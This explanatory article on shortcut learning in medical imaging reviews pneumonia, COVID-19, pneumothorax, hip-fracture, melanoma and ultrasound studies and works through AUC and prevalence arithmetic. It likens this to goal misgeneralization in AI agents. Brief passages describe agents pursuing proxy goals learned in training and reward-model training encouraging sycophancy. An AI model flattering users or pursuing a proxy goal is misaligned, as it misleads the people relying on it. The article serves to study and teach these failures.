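# Shortcut learning in radiology and the detection of misgeneralized goals in AI

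## How a model can be right for the wrong reason

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gets the right answers by relying on something its designers did not intend it to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a standard example, in which an image classifier seems to recognise cows well but misses a cow on a beach because it had learned to respond to grass. The grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow. Researchers have found many such features in medical images, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open problem in that field. An AI agent, a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, can fail in a similar way. Its training may leave it with a goal that was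 only correlated with the one its designers intended.

### Training and testing an X-ray classifier

Suppose a group of hospitals wants software that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its engineers collect past X-rays and attach a label to each, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The classifier itself is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer holds an X-ray as a grid of brightness values, typically from 0 to 255, as Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain in *Convolutional neural networks*, a primer for radiologists. The network turns that grid into a probability of pneumonia, and a formula called the loss function measures how far the probability lies from the label. Under the usual formula, cross-entropy, a pneumonia image that gets a probability of 0.9 adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss. The same image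 with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The training program then works out how the loss L would respond to a small change in each weight w, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it:

w := w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over batch after batch of images.

A network trained to detect pneumonia receives images and labels, but no definition of pneumonia. As Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a task set up in this way does not specify how the network should solve it. If the lettering that one hospital prints in the corner of its films happens to predict the label, weights that respond to the lettering lower the loss just as weights that respond to a cloudy lung do. According to Steinmann and colleagues, networks tend to favour a shortcut when it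 is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant feature. The network may therefore rely on the lettering instead of the lung, because printed letters look much the same on every film while pneumonia varies in appearance.

Engineers check the network on images it has not seen. Yamashita and colleagues describe the normal practice, which is to split the data into a training set, a validation set for adjusting settings, and a test set that is ideally used only once, at the end. Testing on held-out data from the same sources is an internal test. External validation uses data from sources that played no part in training, so it is different from using the "validation set", which comes from the same pool as the rest of the data. An internal test shows whether the network has learned anything that holds beyond the patients it trained on. But a random split puts the same lettering, in the same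 proportions, in both the training and test sets.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with this arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify by position rather than shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures, which could be classified by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so no test on pictures of the same kind can show which rule a network has learned.

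A larger test of the same kind does not help much either. Suppose the lung rule and the lettering rule give different answers on 2 X-rays in every 100. An internal test of 1,000 X-rays will then contain about 20 on which they differ, so a classifier that uses only the lettering can score at most about two percentage points below one that uses the lungs. With 100,000 X-rays, the gap is still two points, measured more exactly. Exposing the lettering rule requires distinguishing cases, which are inputs for which the intended rule and the other rule call for different outputs, and someone has to know to look at those cases separately. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that the problem starts before the final test. Engineers choose between candidate models on validation data that often carry the same misleading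 correlations, so a classifier like the well-known pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers can score well at every stage.

### What the scores measure

Prevalence is the share of a group of people who have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging someone. AUC, or "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

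Take 200 X-rays from two invented hospitals:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Hospital B | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Both | 50 | 150 | 25% |

A classifier that reads only the lettering could give every film from Hospital A a score of 0.4 and every film from Hospital B 0.1, and flag the films from A. Its sensitivity would be 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its specificity 90 out of 150, or 60%. To calculate the AUC, each of the 50 diseased people is paired with each of the 150 healthy ones, which makes 7,500 pairs. The diseased person scores higher in 3,600 (40 × 90) and lower in 600 (10 × 60). The remaining 3,300 are ties, which count half, so the AUC is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70.

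That number looks respectable, but the program has no information about anyone's lungs. If the prevalence were 90% at Hospital A and 10% at Hospital B, the same method would give an AUC of 0.90. Within either hospital, however, every patient gets the same score, so the AUC is exactly 0.5.

In the example, the difference in disease prevalence between the hospitals raises the AUC, whatever the overall prevalence. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* starts from the same observation, that a strong shortcut implies a large difference in prevalence between images with the feature and images without it. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* found that AUC stays mostly flat across a wide range of overall prevalence. People sometimes favour AUC for this stability, but it does not protect against the shortcut.

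### Telling a shortcut from other errors

The internal test exists to catch overfitting. *Presenting artificial intelligence, deep learning, and machine learning studies to clinicians* explains that an overfitted model "learns the individual patients instead of the problem's general features". It does well on the patients it was trained on and badly on new ones, even at the same hospital. By contrast, a model that relies on a shortcut does well on new patients too, and fails only where the shortcut no longer correlates with the disease.

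A confounder is a variable in the world that influences both a model's input and the label. In the invented example, the confounder is the hospital, which determines the lettering on the film and, through the kind of patients it admits, affects how likely pneumonia is. The lettering is the shortcut. Many machine-learning papers would call the lettering a confounder too, but Steinmann and colleagues rightly advise against this, because a shortcut can exist without a confounder. For example, a tube that doctors insert to treat a disease is a consequence of the disease, but a classifier can still use it as a shortcut.

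Steinmann and colleagues also separate correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do. If one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the signature would predict "waterbird" only in that collection. Better sampling can remove the signature correlation, but the link between waterbirds and water would remain even in a perfectly representative set of photographs.

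Test scores also vary by chance because tests are finite, and the outcome of training varies because it begins from random weights. This variation is large enough to mislead. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate by Christodoulou and colleagues that in 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification, the claim to outperform a rival method has a more than 5% chance of being false. Random error in a test score shrinks as the test grows, but the error from a shortcut is systematic, so more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

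Chance and shortcuts are hard to distinguish in practice because chance can determine which shortcut a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. Their AUCs were close together on the standard test set of 3,712 cases, but varied more on 287 cases from a type of camera absent from the training data. The smaller sample could not fully explain the increase in variation.

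The same group trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions performed almost equally well on this task, and their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. But they differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

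D'Amour and colleagues use such results to distinguish two cases, and the difference affects what a remedy can achieve. Sometimes the shortcut carries information that the rest of the image lacks, as when a surgeon has drawn ink around a suspicious mole. A model then has to use the ink to get the best possible score on the training data. In other cases the intended rule would score just as well as the shortcut, and training settles on one or another more or less arbitrarily. Finding no shortcut in one model is therefore weak evidence that the next model trained the same way won't have one.

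### How seldom anyone checks

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) conclude that most current machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces.) They reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. Those 37 papers are themselves about detecting or reducing shortcuts, so they don't represent imaging research at large, and the conclusion is more a judgement about the field than a measured rate.

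*A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* found that only 11 of 34 imaging studies (32%) had tested their models on outside data. According to *Mask of Truth*, researchers who look for shortcuts often investigate a single type of bias and need to know in advance what it is.

### Rewards and proxy goals

Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training an agent, uses a reward instead of the right answers used to train an X-ray classifier. The agent acts in a game, a piece of software or a conversation, and receives a number, the reward, that grades how well things went. The training program then adjusts the agent's weights to make actions that led to high reward more probable and actions that led to low reward less probable, so the average reward rises over many rounds. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains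 that the agent gets feedback on how useful or correct its answer was, instead of a model answer to copy. If two different aims lead to the same actions, they earn the same reward, and the adjustment cannot favour one over the other.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get this kind of training last. They first learn to predict text. Apertus, a Swiss family of openly published models, started with 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the newest versions trained on another 2 to 4 trillion, now including images and sound. As Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents*, a model at this stage continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers next train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses, and then train it with rewards. For some tasks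 a program can check the answer, and Apertus 1.5 was partly trained this way. For others, people rank several responses to the same request, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Its predictions serve as the reward. Barolo notes that rewarding the replies people prefer also encourages sycophancy, since people tend to prefer an agreeable assistant.

A proxy goal is an unintended goal that earned about the same reward as the intended one during training. For example, a history pupil whose teachers reward good marks may come to care about the marks instead of the subject. An exam that tests only facts, such as how many elephants Hannibal had, will not show which the pupil cares about.

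Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps competently pursuing a proxy goal in situations where that goal differs from the intended one. The proxy goal resembles the lettering on the X-ray, which medical imaging already has several ways of finding. Which of those methods would also detect a proxy goal?

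## Shortcuts from where and how an image was taken

The two invented hospitals have a close counterpart in real data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to test whether a pneumonia classifier trained at one would work at another. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had yet tested this for neural networks that read radiology images.

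### The pneumonia study

| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

Two things probably explain the high figure at Mount Sinai. Most of its films came from portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The labelling also differed. A program labelled Mount Sinai's films from the radiologists' reports, and it counted a film as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Part of the gap may therefore come from the labelling rather than from a real difference in how common pneumonia was.

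Zech and colleagues trained the same type of network three times, on Mount Sinai's films, on NIH's films, and on both together. They kept back a fifth of the patients at each of these hospitals for the internal tests and used all of Indiana's films for external validation. These were the AUCs:

| Trained on | Mount Sinai test | NIH test | Both tests pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
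| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The AUC of 0.931 overstates how much adding a second hospital improved the classifier. On Mount Sinai's patients alone it scored 0.805, about the same as the classifier trained without NIH films, and on NIH's patients it did no better than the NIH classifier. The large gain appears only when the test mixes patients from the two hospitals. At Indiana, where cues specific to those hospitals didn't help, the AUC was 0.815.

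That is still the highest of the three Indiana scores, so pooling the data may well have helped a little, but Indiana had only 39 positive films, too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The small number of positive films may also explain why the two single-hospital classifiers showed no significant fall in score at Indiana, though each did at the other large hospital.

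### How a hospital predicts a diagnosis

The effect of prevalence is easiest to see in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a patient whose hospital is known, Bayes' rule gives

odds of pneumonia = odds at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the lungs

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common such lungs are among people with pneumonia than among people without it. Before anyone looks at the lungs, the odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, at Mount Sinai and 0.012/0.988, or 0.012, at NIH. The odds at Mount Sinai are about 43 times those at NIH.

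Suppose a film shows a faint shadow that is twice as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. At Mount Sinai, the shadow raises the odds of pneumonia to 1.04, a probability of 51%. At NIH, it raises them to only 0.024, a probability of 2.4%. A network trained on films from both hospitals therefore lowers its loss by giving very different scores to a film from each, even if the lungs look identical. The NIH film would need evidence 43 times as strong to get the same score as the Mount Sinai film.

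After outside reviewers had read their analysis, Zech and colleagues added a trivial model that ranked patients only by the prevalence at their hospital. Its AUC follows from the size of the test set, which had 8,388 films from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the prevalences in the table, that means about 2,869 positive and 5,519 negative films from Mount Sinai, and 265 positive and 21,797 negative films from NIH. Counting pairs as for the invented hospitals, the positive film scores higher in 62.5 million of the 85.6 million pairs (2,869 × 21,797) and lower in 1.5 million (265 × 5,519), and the other 21.6 million are ties:

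AUC = (62.5 + 10.8) / 85.6 ≈ 0.86

The study reports 0.861. So a model that never looks at an image beats both single-hospital classifiers' scores on their own patients.

Within each hospital, the jointly trained classifier ranked only about 73% to 81% of pairs correctly. But by the same counts, nearly three quarters of all pairs match a positive film from Mount Sinai with a negative one from NIH. To reach 0.931 overall, the classifier must have ranked about 98% or more of these mixed pairs correctly, far better than it could do from the lungs when both films came from the same hospital.

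### Metal markers and inverted images

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can tell hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system each film came from. It was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films, over 99.9% in both cases, and on 95.6% of Indiana films.

To find out how, they made heatmaps showing which regions of a film contributed to the network's answer. Some of the brightest spots fell on a small metal token in the corner. Technicians place these tokens on or beside the patient to mark left and right, and their appearance often varies by hospital. But covering the token would have left plenty of other clues. The researchers divided 100 NIH films into 49 regions each, and in an average film, about 36 of those regions were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least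 95% certainty.

Another network learned to tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it got all 6,254 test films right. The researchers then looked through the images themselves and found that the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's films with the colours inverted, so that air appeared white. Those films also carried distinctive text, and the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. A heatmap is little help in finding an inversion, because it changes every part of the image at once.

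Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. That difference shifts the odds of pneumonia by a factor of only about 1.4, so the department is a much weaker shortcut than the hospital. But it is still a shortcut, so building a classifier for a single hospital does not remove the problem.

These experiments show that the information is available in the images, but not whether a pneumonia classifier uses it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) demonstrates the difference with brain scans from six centres. A common way to study a trained network is to freeze it and train a simple classifier on its output. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, such a classifier identified the scanning centre with a score of 0.948 when the network had already trained on about 41,000 brain scans, and 0.956 when the network had random weights. When Rahbar shrank each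 scan to a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 points and used no network, the score was still 0.95. The centre could be identified before the network had learned anything, so finding it in a network's output reveals very little about what the network learned.

### Changing only the prevalence gap

Zech and colleagues ran a better test of whether the classifier uses the hospital to make its predictions. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Prevalence was 5% for both men and women in every group, but the groups differed in how the sick patients were divided between the hospitals. They trained a new classifier on each group and tested it on new patients from the same mixture and on the films from Indiana. The table also shows the AUC that the hospital alone would give, calculated as above.

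| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence is equal across hospitals, knowing the hospital does not help predict the diagnosis, and the internal and external scores are almost the same. As the difference in prevalence grows in either direction, the internal score rises but the score at Indiana does not. This is strong evidence that the classifiers used the hospital to predict the diagnosis, because a classifier that had become better at detecting disease in the lungs should have improved at Indiana too.

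The evidence that the skewed training data made the classifiers worse at Indiana is much weaker than the evidence that it inflated their internal score. The AUC at Indiana dropped from 0.732 to 0.641, but with 39 positive films the confidence intervals (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

### When every positive image comes from one place

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, positive X-rays were scarce, and developers of COVID-19 classifiers sometimes took all their positive images from one dataset and all their negative images from another. Prevalence is then 100% in one source and 0% in the other, so a network that recognises the source gets an AUC of exactly 1.0. The training data contain no cases that distinguish this network from one that recognises the disease.

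DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) investigated classifiers of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Developers had mostly published instructions for building their models rather than the models themselves (Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*), so the team built a representative version and then hundreds of variants. According to the University of Washington's Allen School, where the three worked, the models kept their high performance on held-out images from the original dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere.

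The team also trained models on a second dataset, whose images all came from a single region. Performance dropped in much the same way on outside data, though the team had expected fewer problems with this dataset. Drawing images from one region is evidently not enough to make the positives and negatives comparable.

To find out why performance fell on outside data, the researchers used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The Allen School account also lists the patient's position among the features that the models relied on. The team then used a generative network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. The altered images usually fooled the classifiers, so the classifiers used at least some of the features that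 the network had changed.

The researchers swapped the written text between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the models' performance depended on the text. The swap doesn't change how the lungs appear, so a change in the output is hard to attribute to disease. Janizek warned that a system may seem to work well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many images.

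DeGrave thought doctors had rarely, if ever, relied on such models, because COVID-19 was normally diagnosed with laboratory tests. But at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Contrast and sharpness

Text and metal tokens are visible, so an engineer could crop them out. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested how much this would achieve. They trained networks to identify which of four large public collections an X-ray came from, a task where guessing is right a quarter of the time. First they cropped every image to the area around the lungs and blacked out the two top corners, where most markers appear. The best network scored 99.3 out of 100 on the F1 scale, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When the researchers blanked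 out everything except the heart and lungs, it scored 99.0.

They then shuffled all the pixels of each cropped image. This destroys every shape and leaves only the mix of light and dark values, but the score was still 62.5. When they instead shuffled larger patches, which preserves the fine texture inside each patch, the score was 97.8. Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture identify the source. Both are present in the lung tissue that a radiologist examines, so cropping cannot remove them.

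Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also found that a network could tell the same four collections apart almost perfectly. They then trained seven types of network to detect disease. One type had an average AUC of 0.944 on the Spanish collection it had trained on, and 0.646 and 0.578 on two American ones. No type was consistently robust, and the size of the drop depended more on the pair of collections than on the type of network. But differences in patients and labels may contribute to these drops, so they don't measure the effect of image quality by itself.

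In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained networks, which they called "shortcut detectives", to detect differences in contrast and sharpness. Both vary with the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's image processing. For contrast, the researchers split 46,894 X-rays with no sign of disease at random into two halves and altered the contrast of one half. Because the split was random, a network that learns to separate the halves can only be using contrast. They built a second set of networks for sharpness in the same way.

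Before using a detective, the researchers tested it in two ways on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health, a Michigan hospital group whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months. On the original images, a detective should be unable to distinguish positives from negatives, and the AUCs were close to chance, between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one class, the detective for that property separated the classes perfectly.

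They then applied the detectives to other COVID-19 datasets. On COVIDx, a widely available public collection, the sharpness detective separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective with 0.81, although neither had ever been trained on a COVID-19 label. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, the AUCs stayed between 0.45 and 0.56. Classifiers trained on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford images then performed very differently:

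| Trained on | Internal AUC | AUC on the three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The classifier with the perfect internal score was close to useless elsewhere, while the one with the modest score kept its performance. Contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole difference, since COVIDx may contain other shortcuts. A detective also finds only the kind of shortcut that someone has thought to train it on, but it can examine a dataset before anyone has trained a disease classifier on it.

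Even when researchers suspect that a network is relying on traces of the scanner, they may be unable to separate those traces from other features of the image. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) saw signs of a shortcut in X-rays from one manufacturer's machines. Those images also had an "R" in the corner, so the researchers could not tell whether the network was responding to the letter or to the machine's characteristic noise.

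### Correcting the scores

If the trouble comes from a difference in prevalence, one remedy is to take that difference back out of the scores. This is the proposal in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. A classifier is calibrated if, among patients who get a score of 0.3, say, 30% have the disease. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a classifier separately for each group it can recognise, so each group's prevalence ends up in its members' scores. The correction converts every score to what it would have been at one common prevalence:

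corrected odds = original odds × (odds at the common prevalence / odds at the group's own prevalence)

The faint shadow had odds of 1.04 at Mount Sinai and 0.024 at NIH. With a common prevalence of 10%, the corrected odds are 0.22 at both sites, a probability of 18%. In practice, the method fits a separate correction for each group on validation data and gives diseased and healthy patients equal total weight.

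The experiments used a different shortcut, the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In the training data, three quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with a quarter of the other patients. In one test set, all the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and none of the others did. A second test set reversed this. On the reversed set, a standard network had an AUC of 0.23, so patients with a collapsed lung usually scored lower than patients without one. Correcting the scores, without retraining the network, raised the AUC to 0.73 on the reversed set but lowered it from nearly 1 to 0.73 on the first set.

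This result is encouraging because it means the network had learned something about collapsed lungs, but the last step of its calculation had given the drain too much weight. The correction also worked on two large medical-image networks that other developers had trained, with their internal weights kept fixed. For one of them, MedSigLIP, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on the reversed set but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on the other set.

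But the correction does not help a classifier compare two patients from the same group, because it rescales both scores in the same way and leaves their order unchanged. It would remove the inflated AUC of 0.931 from the pneumonia classifier of Zech and colleagues, but leave the AUCs within the hospitals at 0.805 and 0.733. The correction would also not always be wanted, since a doctor at Mount Sinai has good reason to prefer a score that reflects how common pneumonia is there.

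The method also requires someone to identify the shortcut beforehand and to know which group each new patient's image belongs to. A film from Indiana, for example, belongs to neither group in the pneumonia study. The same paper offers an alternative that needs the groups only during training, when it penalises the network for giving patients with the same diagnosis different average scores in different groups. The experiments tested both versions only on chest drains, with 100 images in each test set, so their performance on hospital or scanner shortcuts is unknown.

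Neither version could have fixed the COVID-19 classifiers. When one source has only positive images and the other only negative ones, the odds at each group's prevalence are infinite or zero, and no group contains both sick and healthy patients to compare. Researchers then have to prevent the problem when they collect the data. In the Physics World article, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every institution in a study should supply both positive and negative images.

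## Shortcuts from treatment and clinical care

A network gains much less from recognising the hospital if every hospital supplies both positive and negative images. But this precaution does not remove clues that appear on sick patients' images at every hospital because doctors everywhere treat the disease the same way. The best-known example is the chest drain.

### The chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube inserted through the chest wall to let the air out. Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining* that the medical value of pneumothorax software comes from finding patients before the drain goes in. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax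 on frontal chest X-rays* describes a typical use, which is to flag possible emergencies when a radiologist may not see the X-ray promptly, such as overnight.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays to reproduce a published result. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published figure. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which pneumothorax films in the test set showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one. According to the study, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so treated patients dominated the overall score.

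A pneumothorax can kill if left untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The network therefore did best on patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem, and worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. A hospital that bought it for overnight emergencies because of its 0.87 score would be using it mainly on untreated patients.

### Drains and wrong labels

It is less clear how much of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 comes from the drain. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked 50 of the NIH films labelled as pneumothorax. The label was right for 90% of them overall, but for only 60% of those without a drain. Suppose the other 40% show no pneumothorax and the network ranks them at chance. Then even a network that detects real cases with an AUC of 0.94 would score

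0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.76

on the films without drains. Wrong labels could therefore produce the low score by themselves. The 60% is a rough figure, though, since only about ten of the 50 films can have lacked a drain.

The share of pneumothorax films with drains is also uncertain. If the films with and without drains were compared with the same negative films, the overall AUC should be the average of 0.94 and 0.77, weighted by the size of each group. A share of 80% would give 0.91, which is too high. In the version of this test set that Pedersen and colleagues used, 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax films (63%) had a drain, which would give 0.88.

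The high score on the films with drains is better evidence of a shortcut than the low score on the others. Oakden-Rayner found that the lung often no longer appeared collapsed on films with drains, probably because the treatment had worked. Those films still carried the pneumothorax label, which a program had taken from the written reports. A network that relied on the lungs would have had trouble with them, yet the AUC on films with drains was 0.94. Learning to detect the drain would also have helped the network match the labels during training, because the drain may be the only visible sign that agrees with the label once the lung has re-expanded.

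*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* reports an AUC of 0.23 on the test set where only patients without a collapsed lung had drains, which supports the same conclusion. Random errors in the labels move an AUC towards 0.5 but cannot move it below, so the network must have been responding to the drain or to something that came with it.

### Hip fractures and hospital routine

Unlike a drain, which a radiologist can see, some traces of medical care are spread so thinly over an image that nobody would notice them. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) tested what a network could predict, besides fracture, from 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. The tests covered five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and whether there had been a recent fall)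 and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the department, the scanner, the technician, the day of the week and the waiting time.

The network could predict all 19 from the image better than chance. Its AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for the manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority, and 0.78 for fractures. A model given only the facts about the hospital's handling of the case, without the image, detected fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89.

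To find out whether the network was detecting fractures or only these other facts, the researchers changed the patients without fractures in the test set. They first picked them at random, one for each fracture. Then they picked patients who resembled the fracture patients more and more closely. The 2018 preprint by Badgeley and colleagues also gives the sensitivity and specificity for each version:

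| Patients without fractures matched on | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 | 75% | 77% |
| Age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 66% |
| All five facts about the patient | 0.67 | 75% | 55% |
| Facts about the patient and the hospital's handling | 0.52 | 74% | 37% |

With full matching, the network was no better than guessing. Sensitivity barely changed, because each test set contained 207 films with fractures and the threshold hardly moved, but false alarms rose. The network flagged 23% of the randomly chosen patients without fractures, but 63% of those who resembled the fracture patients. Matching on age and sex alone, the most that many datasets would allow, would have revealed almost none of the problem.

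Matching patients closely also makes the diagnosis itself harder, because an older person who has just fallen may have worn or damaged bones without a fracture. That could explain some of the drop in performance, but a network that could detect fractures should still have scored above 0.52.

The scanner predicts a fracture because of decisions staff make before the X-ray. A patient who has fallen and cannot stand is likely to go to a different department, and so a different scanner, from someone with a long-standing ache. Consistent with this explanation, when the researchers matched patients on symptoms, the odds of fracture on the two most-used scanners became equal, even though the researchers had not yet matched on scanner.

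The network was also weak, which probably made it more likely to rely on the shortcut. The researchers shrank each film to 299 × 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the output to ten numbers. A thin fracture line could easily disappear in that process, while the general look of a scanner's images would remain. The researchers also had only 572 films with fractures to train on.

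They ran the same test on a much stronger model, which Gale and colleagues had trained on emergency patients in Adelaide. It had twice as many training films, 12% of which showed a fracture. It cropped each film to the hip joint and kept a resolution of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. The Adelaide records had fewer facts to match on, so the test was less strict. Still, the result suggests that a network relies less on the circumstances of care when the images show the disease clearly.

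### Ink on skin and marks on ultrasound

Surgeons sometimes mark the skin around a suspicious mole with violet ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how these markings affected a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas before and after marking them, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

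| Images | Melanomas found | False alarms among the moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| With the ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of patients with and without drains, because each mole was photographed with and without ink and so served as its own control. The ink more than tripled the false alarms. The AUC fell only slightly, because the ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike and left most of their order intact. The AUC alone would therefore have given little sign that the classifier was now flagging more than half of the harmless moles. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink appeared more often in the training images of melanomas than in those of moles.

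Shortcuts can also affect software that outlines anatomy instead of diagnosing disease. In prenatal ultrasound, a sonographer moves the probe until the right view appears, freezes the image, and adds text and calipers, which are small crosses that mark the ends of a measurement. Archives therefore contain images with calipers already on them. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained a network on such images to outline parts of the fetus and the mother's cervix. They scored each outline against a doctor's on a scale where 100 is a perfect match (twice the area the outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, as a percentage). They then digitally removed the text and calipers and scored the network again.

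| | Head | Abdomen | Femur | Cervix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With text and calipers | 77.0 | 82.1 | 93.8 | 76.3 |
| Text and calipers removed | 70.9 | 78.9 | 91.8 | 71.8 |

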